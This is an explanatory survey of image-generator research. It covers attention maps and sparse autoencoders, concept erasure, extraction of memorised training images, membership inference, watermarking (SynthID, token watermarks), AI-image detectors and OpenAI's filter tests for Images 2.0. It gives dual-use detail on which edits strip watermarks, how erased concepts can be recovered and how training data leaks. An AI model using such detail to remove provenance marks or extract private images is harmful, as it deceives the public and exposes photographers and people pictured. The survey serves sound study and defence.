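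4. To get an outline, keep the pixels that reach at least 40 per cent of the map's highest value.

Tang and colleagues compared these outlines with hand-drawn ones on 100 generated pictures. They measured intersection over union, the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. DAAM averaged 64.8 per cent on common objects. Two shapes of equal size reach that score when about 79 per cent of each overlaps the other. Marking the whole picture as the object scored 20.4 per cent, and the best model trained on human outlines scored 84.0 per cent.

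The maps may also help explain why colours leaked in early diffusion models. Adjectives influenced areas of the image far beyond the nouns they described. When the researchers held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the entire image changed.

A high attention weight between a word and a spot in the image does not prove that the word caused what appears there. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats attention maps as a useful signal but not as true object outlines. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) refines DAAM by choosing the heads most relevant to a concept instead of averaging all heads. DAAM needs adapting for newer diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1, which process words and patches in one joint sequence and have no separate cross-attention layers.

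### Features that change role during denoising

Word maps cover only the words in the prompt. To look for anything else, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a large network's activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a list of thousands. For an activation vector a:

h = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (a − b)))

â = W_dec · h + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b so that â comes close to a. Each column of W_dec is one feature, a direction in the activations. Researchers name a feature by checking what the pictures show where it is active.

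Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations from 200,000 prompts, with separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run. To label the features, they generated another 40,000 pictures, had software outline the objects, and matched the outlines to the areas where each feature was active.

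They then tried to predict from the first step alone where each object in a new picture would end up. The predictions scored about 0.26 on intersection over union, although the model's estimate of the picture at that step showed nothing recognisable. The score is modest, because marking the whole picture scored 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' test, which used different images.

The team's interventions are more convincing. The researchers strengthened a feature f by adding a multiple of it to the activations, a ← a + β·f. The effect depended on the step, so a feature's label is incomplete unless it includes the step at which the feature acts. In the early steps, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the image. The same intervention failed in the middle steps, when the layout had settled. Adding a "cartoon" feature in the middle steps changed the style and kept the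 layout, while adding it early rearranged the scene without making it a cartoon. In the last steps, only fine texture changed.

The technique also works on larger models. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1, found their features easier to interpret than individual neurons, and used those features to steer image generation. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the separate autoencoders with one shared across all attention blocks and denoising steps, so researchers can follow a feature through a whole run.

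*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) notes that many interpretability methods need a probe or a dictionary of features prepared beforehand, so researchers can't use them to ask open-ended questions about what a model is doing. It also describes safety systems that read the activations during generation and stop an unsafe picture before it is finished. Such a monitor has to suit the generator's architecture, unlike a filter on finished images.

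### Inside an autoregressive generator

In an autoregressive model, researchers can compute a sequence's token probabilities with and without the prompt to see which tokens the prompt made more likely.

Attention is harder to use. *Anchor Token Matching* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined LlamaGen, which generates tokens in raster order. Its attention from image tokens to prompt words held little information about layout, so a DAAM-style map would show little. Attention among the image tokens followed the shapes in the picture much more closely.

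Hu and colleagues also disturbed tokens at different points in the sequence and measured structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical pictures. Disturbing the first 20 per cent of tokens changed the score by 0.56, and disturbing the last 20 per cent changed it by 0.08. Some of this sevenfold gap follows from the order of generation, because an early disturbance can affect the whole picture and a late one only the bottom fifth. That difference in area alone might account for a fivefold gap.

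*Understand Before You Generate* (2025) applied linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, to autoregressive image generators. The probes' accuracy was very low at the first steps of generation and fell again after step 192. The paper concludes that these models rely mainly on the prompt and nearby tokens, and are poor at modeling the image as a whole. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) used probes on diffusion transformers to find attention heads whose activations indicate whether a requested object is present.

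For next-scale prediction, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, developed a method called LoCo that finds where a subject enters the picture:

1. Write many prompts that contain the subject, such as Batman walking in a snowy forest, and a neutral version of each with "a person" instead.
2. At every layer, scale and position, measure how much information arrives from the subject's words. For each head, this is the sum Σ a_j · v_j, where a_j is the attention weight on word j and v_j is the vector that the word contributes. The score is the length of these sums joined into one vector.
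3. Average the scores over the prompts and rank every combination of layer, scale and position.
4. At the top 5 per cent, replace the prompt's input with that of the neutral version and check whether the subject disappears.

On 4,703 test prompts for the model Infinity-8B, this swap cut detections of nudity from 211 to 55 without retraining. This is good evidence that the chosen positions help produce the subject. However, picture quality worsened, with FID (lower is better) rising from 29.3 to 52.4.

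About 95 per cent of the signal that Jiang and colleagues intercepted was in the first two of ten scales, before the picture had any detail. So early steps seem to matter most in next-scale models as well as in diffusion models.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found signs that multimodal language models develop features shared between language and vision. If a generator had such features too, a researcher could find one using text and monitor it while the model generates an image. But *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge transfers unevenly between generating images of a subject and answering questions about it, so a feature found through text might contribute little to image generation.

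### Subtracting a concept from a diffusion model

Concept removal, also called erasure, changes a model's weights or activations so that it no longer produces a given subject or style. Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, is an early method that many later ones build on. It starts with two copies of the model, a frozen teacher (marked * below) and a student that will change. For an unwanted concept c, the teacher supplies a target:

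ε_target = ε*(x_t, ∅) − η · [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ∅)]

The bracket is the difference that guidance uses to strengthen a prompt. Here the method subtracts it, and η sets how strongly. Suppose that for one number in the noisy image the teacher predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "church". At η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, on the opposite side of the neutral prediction. The student learns to give that answer whenever the prompt asks for a church:

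L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_target‖²

After enough training, the word steers the picture away from churches, and no separate filter has to recognise it.

### Why tokens need different training

The same subtraction seems to work for tokens, with logits z in place of noise:

z_target = z_∅ − η · (z_c − z_∅)

Suppose the next token can be either a pointed window or a plain wall. The window has a logit of 4 for the prompt "church" and 2 for an empty prompt, while the wall has a logit of 3 for both. Given the prompt "church", the original model picks the window 73 per cent of the time. At η = 1, the window's target logit is 0, and its probability falls to about 5 per cent.

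The difficulty is giving the two predictions the same context. A diffusion teacher makes both from the same noisy image, so only the prompt differs. If an autoregressive teacher generates one sequence with the prompt and another without it, the first may contain part of a church tower and the second part of a beach. Their logits then differ mostly because the pictures do. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) found in *Obliviate* that training on targets built from such logits ruined the pictures of Liquid, an open autoregressive model, well before it removed the Coca-Cola logo.

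Obliviate generates one sequence with the unwanted prompt and makes both predictions on that sequence. It also changes the loss so that the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution at every position. Many different tokens can produce nearly the same patch, so training towards a single correct token penalises good alternatives. In a test on Liquid, matching the distribution gave an FID of 15.4, compared with 23.2 for single-token targets, and removed nudity better on three of four prompt sets.

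Next-scale models have a related problem, because an error at a coarse scale affects every finer one. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues addressed it with S-VARE in *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025). During training, the student model receives tokens that the original model generated from a neutral prompt, so it only has to change its response to the unwanted word. The loss skips tokens that are already nearly right, and a second loss keeps the student's outputs for neutral prompts close to the original model's.

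Concepts may also be harder to isolate in a model built on a language model. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple adaptation of the 2023 method to Janus-Pro that trained on randomly chosen patches. The adaptation damaged the pictures, and removing "nudity" did not affect prompts with the word "naked". Their own method, EAR, groups neighbouring tokens into windows and trains only on windows where the unwanted concept makes a clear difference.

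### How much disappears, and at what cost

The table gives results for the four methods. Each paper's FID values come from its own set of images, so readers can compare the values within a row but not between papers.

| Method and model | Target | Detected before | Detected after | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR, Janus-Pro | nudity | 57.7% of prompts | 24.8% | 25.4, 50.4 |
| EAR, Janus-Pro | churches | 100% | 11% | 25.4, 29.6 |
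| EAR, Janus-Pro | Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.4, 32.3 |
| S-VARE, Infinity-2B | nudity | 158 detections | 5 | 31.1, 32.8 |
| Obliviate, Liquid | nudity | 45.8% of pictures | 3.7% | 14.2, 15.4 |
| Obliviate, Janus-Pro | nudity | 62.1% | 18.1% | 12.4, 12.3 |
| Obliviate, Emu3-Gen | Coca-Cola logo | 98.7% | 4.1% | 12.1, 14.2 |
| LoCo with retraining, Infinity-8B | nudity | 211 detections | 75 | 29.3, 29.9 |
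| LoCo with retraining, Infinity-8B | violence | 1,282 detections | 306 | 29.3, 30.1 |

S-VARE cut detections from 158 to 5 on prompts that name the subject outright. On prompts from real users, which are often less direct, detections fell from 362 to 97. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result on the larger Infinity model, where S-VARE cut detections from 211 to 82.

A method with a high removal rate can also badly damage the model's other output. In the same comparison, a method called CAT left only 25 detections, but its FID rose to 170.7 because the edited model often drew generic clothed figures whatever the prompt. Zhong and colleagues measured this kind of damage by counting ordinary body parts such as feet, and found 112 in the original model's pictures and 57 in S-VARE's. Two versions of the 2023 diffusion method, adapted to next-scale prediction, left 21 and 26 detections of nudity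 but only 2 and 6 ordinary body parts. The basic idea of the diffusion method therefore works for next-scale prediction once researchers fix the context, but it removes far more than the target.

Sometimes a model appears safe only because it fails to interpret the prompt. Fan and colleagues noticed that Janus-Pro produced almost the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, for many different nudity prompts, before and after concept removal. A detector would count these pictures as clean, but they don't show whether the removal worked.

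Removing several concepts together is harder than removing one. Obliviate completely removed one or two kinds of object from Janus-Pro, but when it targeted five, the model still drew them in 47.6 per cent of pictures on average. The model's score on GenEval, which tests how well a model follows prompts, fell from 79.4 to about 75.

Removed concepts can often be recovered. Yimeng Zhang and colleagues showed this for diffusion models in a 2024 paper, and *SharedSAE* finds traces of erased concepts in the activations after removal. The evidence for autoregressive models is thinner. Zhong and colleagues tested resistance with hostile prompts that others had written for diffusion models, and Shakibania and colleagues left attacks aimed at their own method to future work. The low figures in the table measure how the models respond to existing prompt collections. A determined attacker might do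 better, so a vendor that removes a concept still needs filters.

### Missing weights and missing labels

Outside researchers have neither the weights of ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor a description of its architecture. If they had the weights and the code to run them, they could read the architecture from the code. A description alone would not let them compute attention maps or retrain layers. Every method in this section needs access to the network's internals, so none would become usable on the product if only its architecture family were disclosed.

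The name could still help indirectly, by showing which open models resemble the product closely enough to stand in for it. If OpenAI said that Images 2.0 was autoregressive, a researcher could set aside FLUX.1 and other pure diffusion models, but many different designs would remain. Besides the hybrid BLIP3-o, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists several other open models that both interpret and generate images. Emu3 and Janus-Pro are purely autoregressive, but Janus-Pro encodes images separately for interpretation and generation. Show-o predicts text token by token but generates images by filling in masked tokens.

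It therefore matters how well findings transfer between models of one family, and the results are mixed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, used the same measurements to look for attention sinks in two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and in the next-scale model Infinity-2B. Attention sinks are positions that attract far more attention than their content seems to justify. In Infinity, the first token was the strongest sink in 37.5 per cent of the attention heads analysed. In both diffusion models, the first position was the strongest sink in under 1 per cent of heads, and sinks tended to form near the boundary between text and image or at the picture's corners.

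This looks like a difference between families, although one autoregressive model can't show what the whole family does. The two diffusion models also differed from each other. The heads with the strongest sinks were in layers 39 to 47 of FLUX.1, while a single head near the start of the network dominated in Z-Image, so a researcher who had studied only FLUX.1 would have looked in the wrong layers of Z-Image. Late in generation, about half of FLUX.1's sinks were in the image, compared with 13 per cent of Z-Image's.

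Autoregressive models vary at least as much. Attention to the prompt held little layout information in LlamaGen, but in Infinity, Jiang and colleagues' maps for nudity often traced a human outline. The two teams measured attention somewhat differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Shakibania and colleagues used one method on three models that all predict discrete tokens, and tried to remove gore from each:

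| Model | Gore detected before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 87.7% | 39.1% | 55% |
| Emu3-Gen | 86.9% | 56.8% | 35% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.7% | 77.8% | 18% |

Someone who knew only that a fourth model was autoregressive would have little basis for predicting its result.

Broader findings may transfer better. Tinaz and colleagues expect other diffusion models to learn similar concepts, though they did not test this. They think the concepts come mostly from training to remove noise and less from the network's exact design. Shabalin and colleagues' work on FLUX.1 shows that sparse autoencoders also work on a newer design, but it does not show that FLUX.1's features match those of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

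All these experiments used open models, so they give no direct evidence about whether their findings hold for closed ones. A researcher can use an open model to predict how a closed product will behave, then test the prediction with prompts. For example, DAAM suggests that changing "red" to "blue" in a prompt for a car may also alter the street behind it. The researcher could send both prompts to the product many times and compare the backgrounds. But even if the backgrounds changed as predicted, this would not show that the two models share a mechanism, because in an autoregressive model a single changed token can alter everything after it.

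## Memorised training images, watermarks and detection

Image generators sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly. The copy may be somebody's private photograph or an artist's work, and a filter for violence or nudity would let it through. Testers can look for copies by generating very many images or by examining the network directly. What they can learn from the network depends partly on whether it uses diffusion or autoregression.

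### Copies from diffusion models

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for copies in Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures are public. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random seeds normally give different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised picture and compared it with the originals. They confirmed 94 copies with a strict limit on pixel differences, and 109 by eye. Most showed a recognisable person.

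Nearly all the copied pictures occurred at least 100 times in the training set, though the search had targeted duplicates. Google's Imagen, another diffusion model, copied at a higher rate. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 pictures tested, and also three of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once in its training data. A similar search of 10,000 unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion found no copies. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network and its longer training on a smaller dataset. Two diffusion models can therefore differ greatly in how much they memorise.

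A newer method needs no captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, for up to 10,000 rounds. With enough noise, the picture kept changing until it reached a scene that the model restored round after round. One run stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds. A reverse image search found nearly the same room on shopping sites, where sellers had pasted different artworks onto one template. The method requires control over the amount of noise at each round, which closed products usually don't give users. It also can't be applied to a model that only predicts discrete tokens, because that model has no noise to adjust.

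### Why token probabilities help

Membership inference can reveal that a picture was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it. The tester computes a score for the picture and calls it a training picture if the score exceeds a threshold. To compare tests, researchers fix the false-positive rate, which is the share of unseen pictures that the test wrongly flags. They then measure the true-positive rate, which is the share of training pictures that it finds. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, random guessing finds 1 per cent of the training pictures.

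Several recent tests start from the same comparison that guidance uses, between predictions with and without the prompt:

Δ = log p(z | c) − log p(z | ∅)

Δ, the increase in a picture's log-probability when the model is given its caption, tends to be larger if the model was trained on that picture and caption. In an autoregressive model, the tester can compute Δ exactly by adding up small contributions from every token. Suppose the caption raises the probability of each of 256 tokens by 10 per cent for a training picture and by 5 per cent for an unseen one. The difference at any single token would be hard to notice, but the totals, in natural logs, are 24.4 and 12.5. For a diffusion model, the tester has to estimate Δ from denoising errors, which vary with the noise.

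*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven autoregressive models with eight diffusion models, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.27 million labelled photographs. It uses 10,000 training pictures and 10,000 unseen ones. It also tries dataset inference, which pools the scores of many pictures to test whether a whole collection was in the training data.

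| Model | Design | Training pictures found at 1% false positives | Pictures needed to identify a dataset | Training pictures reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | next-scale, discrete tokens | 94.57% | 4 | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | one discrete token at a time | 49.80% | 8 | 36 |
| MAR-H | continuous tokens, diffusion head | 3.40% | 300 | 5 |
| VAR-d16 | small next-scale model | 3.05% | 100 | 0 |
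| Highest leakage among diffusion models | diffusion | 6.38% | 200 | not tested |

To reproduce training pictures, the team first fed each one to the model as tokens and selected 5,000 that it predicted especially well. They then supplied only the first tokens of each picture and let the model complete the rest. This took far fewer generations than the 175 million for Stable Diffusion, but the tester must already have the training picture, whereas Nasr and colleagues generated from captions alone. Although the 698 pictures show how much VAR-d30 had stored, they are not evidence that someone without the originals could recover them.

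Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest three reasons why autoregressive models leak more. The models output exact probabilities, they make many predictions about each picture during training, and each token gives the tester some new information. MAR-H is autoregressive but leaked about as little as the diffusion models. This fits the first reason, since MAR's diffusion head provides no token probabilities. It also makes the label "autoregressive" alone a poor guide to the risk.

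Model size explains much of the rest. VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest diffusion model in the comparison. VAR-d16, with 310 million, had a lower membership score than the highest-scoring diffusion model. Across all nineteen models, the true-positive rate correlated at 0.87 with size and 0.38 with being autoregressive. For dataset inference, however, being autoregressive was a better predictor than size. Captions may matter too, since a version of VAR-d16 trained with captions scored 6.11 per cent, twice the original's score.

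The families could also appear to differ only because the available tests vary in strength. To check this, the researchers tested every model using only its training loss. VAR-d30's score fell from 94.57 to 4.95 per cent, while the diffusion models stayed around 1 per cent, no better than guessing. A gap remained, but this simpler test was poorly suited to diffusion models. It measured each picture's loss at one random noise level, and Nasr and colleagues had already found that the choice of level strongly affects the result. By choosing a good level and training 16 comparison models, they identified 71 per cent of the training pictures in small diffusion models at the same false-positive rate.

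The best-supported conclusion is that large models with discrete tokens can expose their training data very clearly to a tester who has the models' probabilities. *ICAS* (2025) also found next-scale models especially vulnerable. But these experiments used models trained on the same pictures many times, 400 times in the case of one RAR model. Commercial generators are trained on much larger collections, probably with fewer repeats of most pictures, so testers are unlikely to reach a 95 per cent detection rate on them.

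Membership tests have another weakness in both families, because a model also gives high scores to pictures it generated itself, many of which end up on the web. In *MGI*, Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026) ran tests on 169 training pictures that RAR-XXL had memorised and on the model's near-copies of them. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, three existing tests found at most 3 per cent of the true positives, while their new method found 93.5 per cent.

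A new detection method passes a picture through the model's image compressor and measures how much it changes. A generated picture usually changes less than a photograph because it has already come out of the compressor's decoder. An outsider can't use this method on a closed product unless the vendor shares the compressor. Knowing only the model's architecture family wouldn't help, because the method depends on the particular network.

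### Testing for leaks from outside

A user of ChatGPT receives pictures and no token probabilities, so the strongest tests on autoregressive models won't work. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, developed a test that needs only prompts and outputs:

1. Take the suspect picture's caption, or write one with captioning software.
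2. Ask a language model for variations that change the wording, the style or the subject.
3. Generate pictures from the original caption and from each variation, ten times each.
4. Measure how closely the results match the suspect picture, and how much the match weakens when the caption changes.

The test assumes that a model which has learned a particular picture will keep producing similar ones after small changes to the caption. On four versions of Stable Diffusion, it found 14 to 18 per cent of training pictures at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. This is not accurate enough to determine whether a single photograph was used in training. If one in ten of a photographer's pictures had been in the training set, and the test found 15 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, only a quarter of the flagged pictures would have been in the training set.

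Testing a collection works much better than testing a single picture, because the small signals add up. With sets of 30 pictures, a set from the training data scored above an unseen set more than 95 per cent of the time. An artist with a large portfolio could therefore learn more than someone checking one photograph. The artist would still need a comparison set of similar pictures that the model could not have seen, such as unpublished work.

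On the next-scale model Infinity, the same test found 15.2 per cent of training pictures, about the same as on Stable Diffusion. Testers thus seem to lose their large advantage on autoregressive models when they see only finished pictures. This is one model, though, and its developers hadn't fully disclosed its training data, so Qi and colleagues may have wrongly counted some pictures as seen or unseen. Kowalczuk and colleagues left Infinity out of their own tests because of this incomplete disclosure.

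That problem is worse for closed products. The team also tested DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and reports that its method beat an earlier black-box test on all three. It treated pictures from LAION-2B, a public list of web images, as training data, and photographs posted on Flickr after 1 January 2025 as unseen. OpenAI and Google haven't confirmed that they trained on the LAION pictures. The test could also have detected a difference between older and newer pictures. A simple classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, which makes an obvious difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a subtle one.

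A tester can also look for copies of training images in a closed product's output. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) recovered training images from Midjourney v4. Some copies changed only part of the original picture, which makes them harder to find by comparing whole images. Newer systems still produced these partial copies after their developers had removed duplicates from the training set.

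To check for memorised training images, a tester needs likely captions and enough money to generate many pictures from each. If the product rewrites prompts, the exact caption may never reach the generator, so finding no copies is weak evidence that it has memorised none. The test would be the same if the product were known to be autoregressive, but an auditor with deeper access would then know to ask whether the tokens are discrete and, if so, to request their probabilities.

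### Three places to put a watermark

A vendor can place a watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise, in an autoregressive model's choice of tokens, or in the finished image. The first two methods depend on how the generator works.

Tree-Ring, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known watermark placed in a diffusion model's starting noise. The vendor adds a secret ring-shaped pattern to the noise's frequencies, and the model turns that noise into an ordinary-looking picture. To check a picture, the vendor runs the sampler backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the pattern. The mark influences the whole composition, so it can survive many changes to individual pixels. According to *ClusterMark* (2025), recent marks made during diffusion have proved highly robust. But they need a diffusion stage, and an outsider without the network can't run the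 sampler backwards.

To watermark images made from discrete tokens, researchers have borrowed a method from language models. A secret key divides the codebook into "green" and "red" tokens, and the generator adds a small bonus δ to the logits of the green ones. With δ = 2, a 25 per cent chance of selecting a green token rises to 71 per cent. A picture of 256 tokens would then contain about 182 green ones, compared with about 64 without the watermark. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates how likely such a high count would be by chance.

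But the detector receives a picture and has to turn it back into tokens. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, found that only 66 per cent of tokens came back unchanged from unedited pictures, compared with 99.5 per cent for text. Image tokenisers learn to preserve how a picture looks, not which tokens produced it. In the example above, re-encoding would leave about 142 green tokens, still far too many to be chance. But strong JPEG compression reduced the share of unchanged tokens to 31 per cent, and mirroring the picture reduced it to 1 per cent. After mirroring, the expected count would be about 65 green tokens, almost the same as for an unmarked picture.

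Jovanović and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the decoder and a separate copy of the encoder so that more tokens survived. They also added a second, ordinary watermark to each quarter of the picture so that the detector can identify whether somebody has flipped, rotated or cropped it. The table gives detection rates for marked 256×256 pictures from an early autoregressive model, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. CIN, MBRS, TrustMark and WAM are watermarks that a vendor adds after generation.

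| Watermark | Unedited | Blur, compression, brightness | Flips, rotations, crops | Deliberate removal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, basic version | 99% | 26% | 1% | 43% |
| Tokens, improved version | 98% | 83% | 82% | 69% |
| CIN | 100% | 96% | 0% | 3% |
| MBRS | 100% | 98% | 2% | 36% |
| TrustMark | 100% | 98% | 75% | 40% |
| WAM | 100% | 89% | 98% | 6% |

All six methods work on unedited pictures, so a vendor's claim that its watermark is reliable means little without a list of the edits it survives. The improved token method held up best against deliberate removal, while TrustMark and WAM did well on ordinary edits. The improved token method resists flips and crops because of the second watermark, which would work on pictures from any generator.

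Other researchers group similar tokens to handle the changes caused by re-encoding. In *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025), the secret key selects a group of tokens, so the mark survives if one token is swapped for another in the same group. *ClusterMark* takes a similar approach and reports much better resistance to image changes. The method of Jovanović and colleagues doesn't work for continuous tokens or for hybrids of autoregression and diffusion. A vendor with a hybrid could mark the noise of its diffusion stage, or mark the finished picture, which doesn't depend on the architecture.

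### SynthID and C2PA

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system, in which one network adds an almost invisible signal to a finished picture and another detects it. Because the first network runs after generation, Google can use it with any model and replace the model without redesigning the watermark. The watermark can also carry a short message, which Google can adapt to different models and users. By October 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

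Google's paper explains its priorities and the attacks it considered. It measures detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a stricter standard than most research uses. The stricter rate matters because websites may check almost everything people upload. Among a billion unmarked pictures, it gives a million false alarms, while the 1 per cent rate in the table above would give ten million. In the published measurements, SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, did better than the other methods tested in both picture quality and robustness. These measurements don't directly cover the version used on Google's own products.

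OpenAI disclosed much less at first. In its card for Images 2.0, it promised an imperceptible, robust and "content-specific" watermark and internal tools to check whether a picture came from its products. It did not explain where the mark goes or how many edited pictures the tools recognise. In September 2026, in its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI identified the watermark as Google DeepMind's SynthID and said that it covers ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the developer service. It did not specify the SynthID version or give detection rates.

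SynthID works with any image generator, so its use in Images 2.5 doesn't reveal the model's architecture. For the same reason, a tester can evaluate the watermark without knowing the architecture. They could generate a few thousand pictures, compress and crop them, and submit them to a detector along with ordinary photographs. They would need access to the detector and permission to use it at that scale.

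Access to detectors is still limited. When Gowal and colleagues wrote their paper, only trusted testers could use the verification service. In November 2025 Google began letting users of its Gemini app upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI had made it. That helps someone with one suspicious picture, but measuring error rates properly takes thousands of checks. Google has reason to be cautious, because attackers could use unlimited checks to learn how to remove or forge the watermark. Neither of OpenAI's two cards describes a way for outsiders to check the watermark.

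Both cards also say that images will carry C2PA metadata, a signed record attached to the file that can name the product that made the image. The standard is public, so anyone with suitable software can read the record and verify the signature. But websites often strip metadata when people upload pictures, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. The watermark is more durable but harder for outsiders to check. A picture with neither may still be machine-made.

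### Detectors for unmarked pictures

Some generators add no watermark, so researchers train detectors to recognise generated pictures from traces of the generation process, which differ between designs. A diffusion model's decoder can leave regular patterns where it enlarges the compressed image, while a discrete-token model can use its codebook differently from how it is used to encode real photographs. In 2025 Yanran Zhang and colleagues built a detector based on these codebook differences and a benchmark of seven autoregressive models to test it. A detector trained only on diffusion images may miss pictures from autoregressive models.

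But detectors can also fail within one family. GenImage, a 2023 dataset that many researchers use to train detectors, contains pictures from seven diffusion models and one GAN. Its developers trained an ordinary image classifier to tell real photographs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures. The classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on version 1.5 but close to chance on ADM, another diffusion model. The two versions of Stable Diffusion share most of their design and history, which seems to have mattered more than the fact that all three models use diffusion.

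In April 2025, Yan and colleagues tested seven detectors on GPT-4o's images. Most of the detectors had been trained on the GenImage dataset, which contains no images from GPT-4o or any similar autoregressive system.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CNN-spot | 73.81% |
| UnivFD | 75.58% |
| CLIP (LoRA) | 77.81% |
| NPR | 78.25% |
| DRCT | 88.24% |
| Effort | 94.75% |
| FakeVLM | 99.60% |

All seven detectors did better than guessing, so they still had some value on an unfamiliar product. Their results vary widely, but we can't attribute the differences to the generator family, because FakeVLM had a different training set and the detectors differ in design. DRCT, a detector built for diffusion images, did better than four others, but Effort did better than DRCT, so we can't tell from the ranking whether GPT-4o has a diffusion stage.

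The report on this test also contradicts itself. The text says that most of the detectors exceeded 95 per cent, but in the table only FakeVLM does. The text also gives NPR's score as 99 per cent, but the table lists 78.25, which is no better than the middle of the group. This affects the argument about GPT-4o's design, because NPR looks for traces of upscaling and Yan and colleagues used its supposed success as evidence of a built-in upscaler.

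The two figures could both be right if they measure different things. Suppose NPR detected 99 per cent of GPT-4o's pictures, and the 78.25 per cent is its accuracy on equal numbers of generated and real ones. It would then have called 42.5 per cent of the real photographs fake. The researchers don't give this explanation, and it would do little to support their argument, because a detector that finds signs of enlargement in two-fifths of real photographs is poor evidence of an upscaler.

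A detector builder can avoid most of the uncertainty about architecture by collecting pictures from the product itself. Livne and colleagues' network learned to recognise individual generators from such examples. A builder who has thousands of pictures from Images 2.6 can train on them directly and gains little from knowing the architecture family. Knowing the family would be more useful just before or after a launch, when few pictures are available and the builder has to choose open models to train on. Even then, a description of the decoder and upscaler would probably help more.

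The collection also needs regular updates, because OpenAI released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 within seven months, and a new decoder could change the traces even if the family stayed the same. If every training picture from ChatGPT carries a SynthID watermark, the detector may learn to recognise that, and would then perform badly on pictures that had lost it. A builder can check for this by adding the same watermark to real photographs and seeing whether the detector classifies them as fake, but that requires access to the network that adds the watermark.

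## Safety tests run on deployed generators

A tester can measure how often a product shows people harmful pictures without knowing how it generates them. The test needs a set of prompts, a way to judge the pictures, and enough attempts to count rare failures. Vendors run such tests before release, and some publish the results. Vendors can also examine the pictures their filters block, which outsiders never see.

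### Two modes of Images 2.0

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged each picture against company policy, and the consensus of ten judgements decided whether it counted as a violation. OpenAI then worked out which violating pictures its filters would have caught. It did this for both the instant mode, which generates the picture straight away, and the thinking mode, which plans first.

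| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

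The thinking mode has a larger total because it produced so few violating images at first that OpenAI reran the same prompts to get enough of them.

Recall, the share of violating pictures that the filters catch, is almost nine points lower in thinking mode. Yet the two modes would have shown users violating pictures at nearly the same rate, because that rate also depends on how many such pictures the system makes:

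share shown = share violating × (1 − recall)

This gives 22.0% × 3.94% ≈ 0.87% for instant mode and 6.68% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84% for thinking mode. The first group had only 27 misses, so chance alone could easily produce a gap this size.

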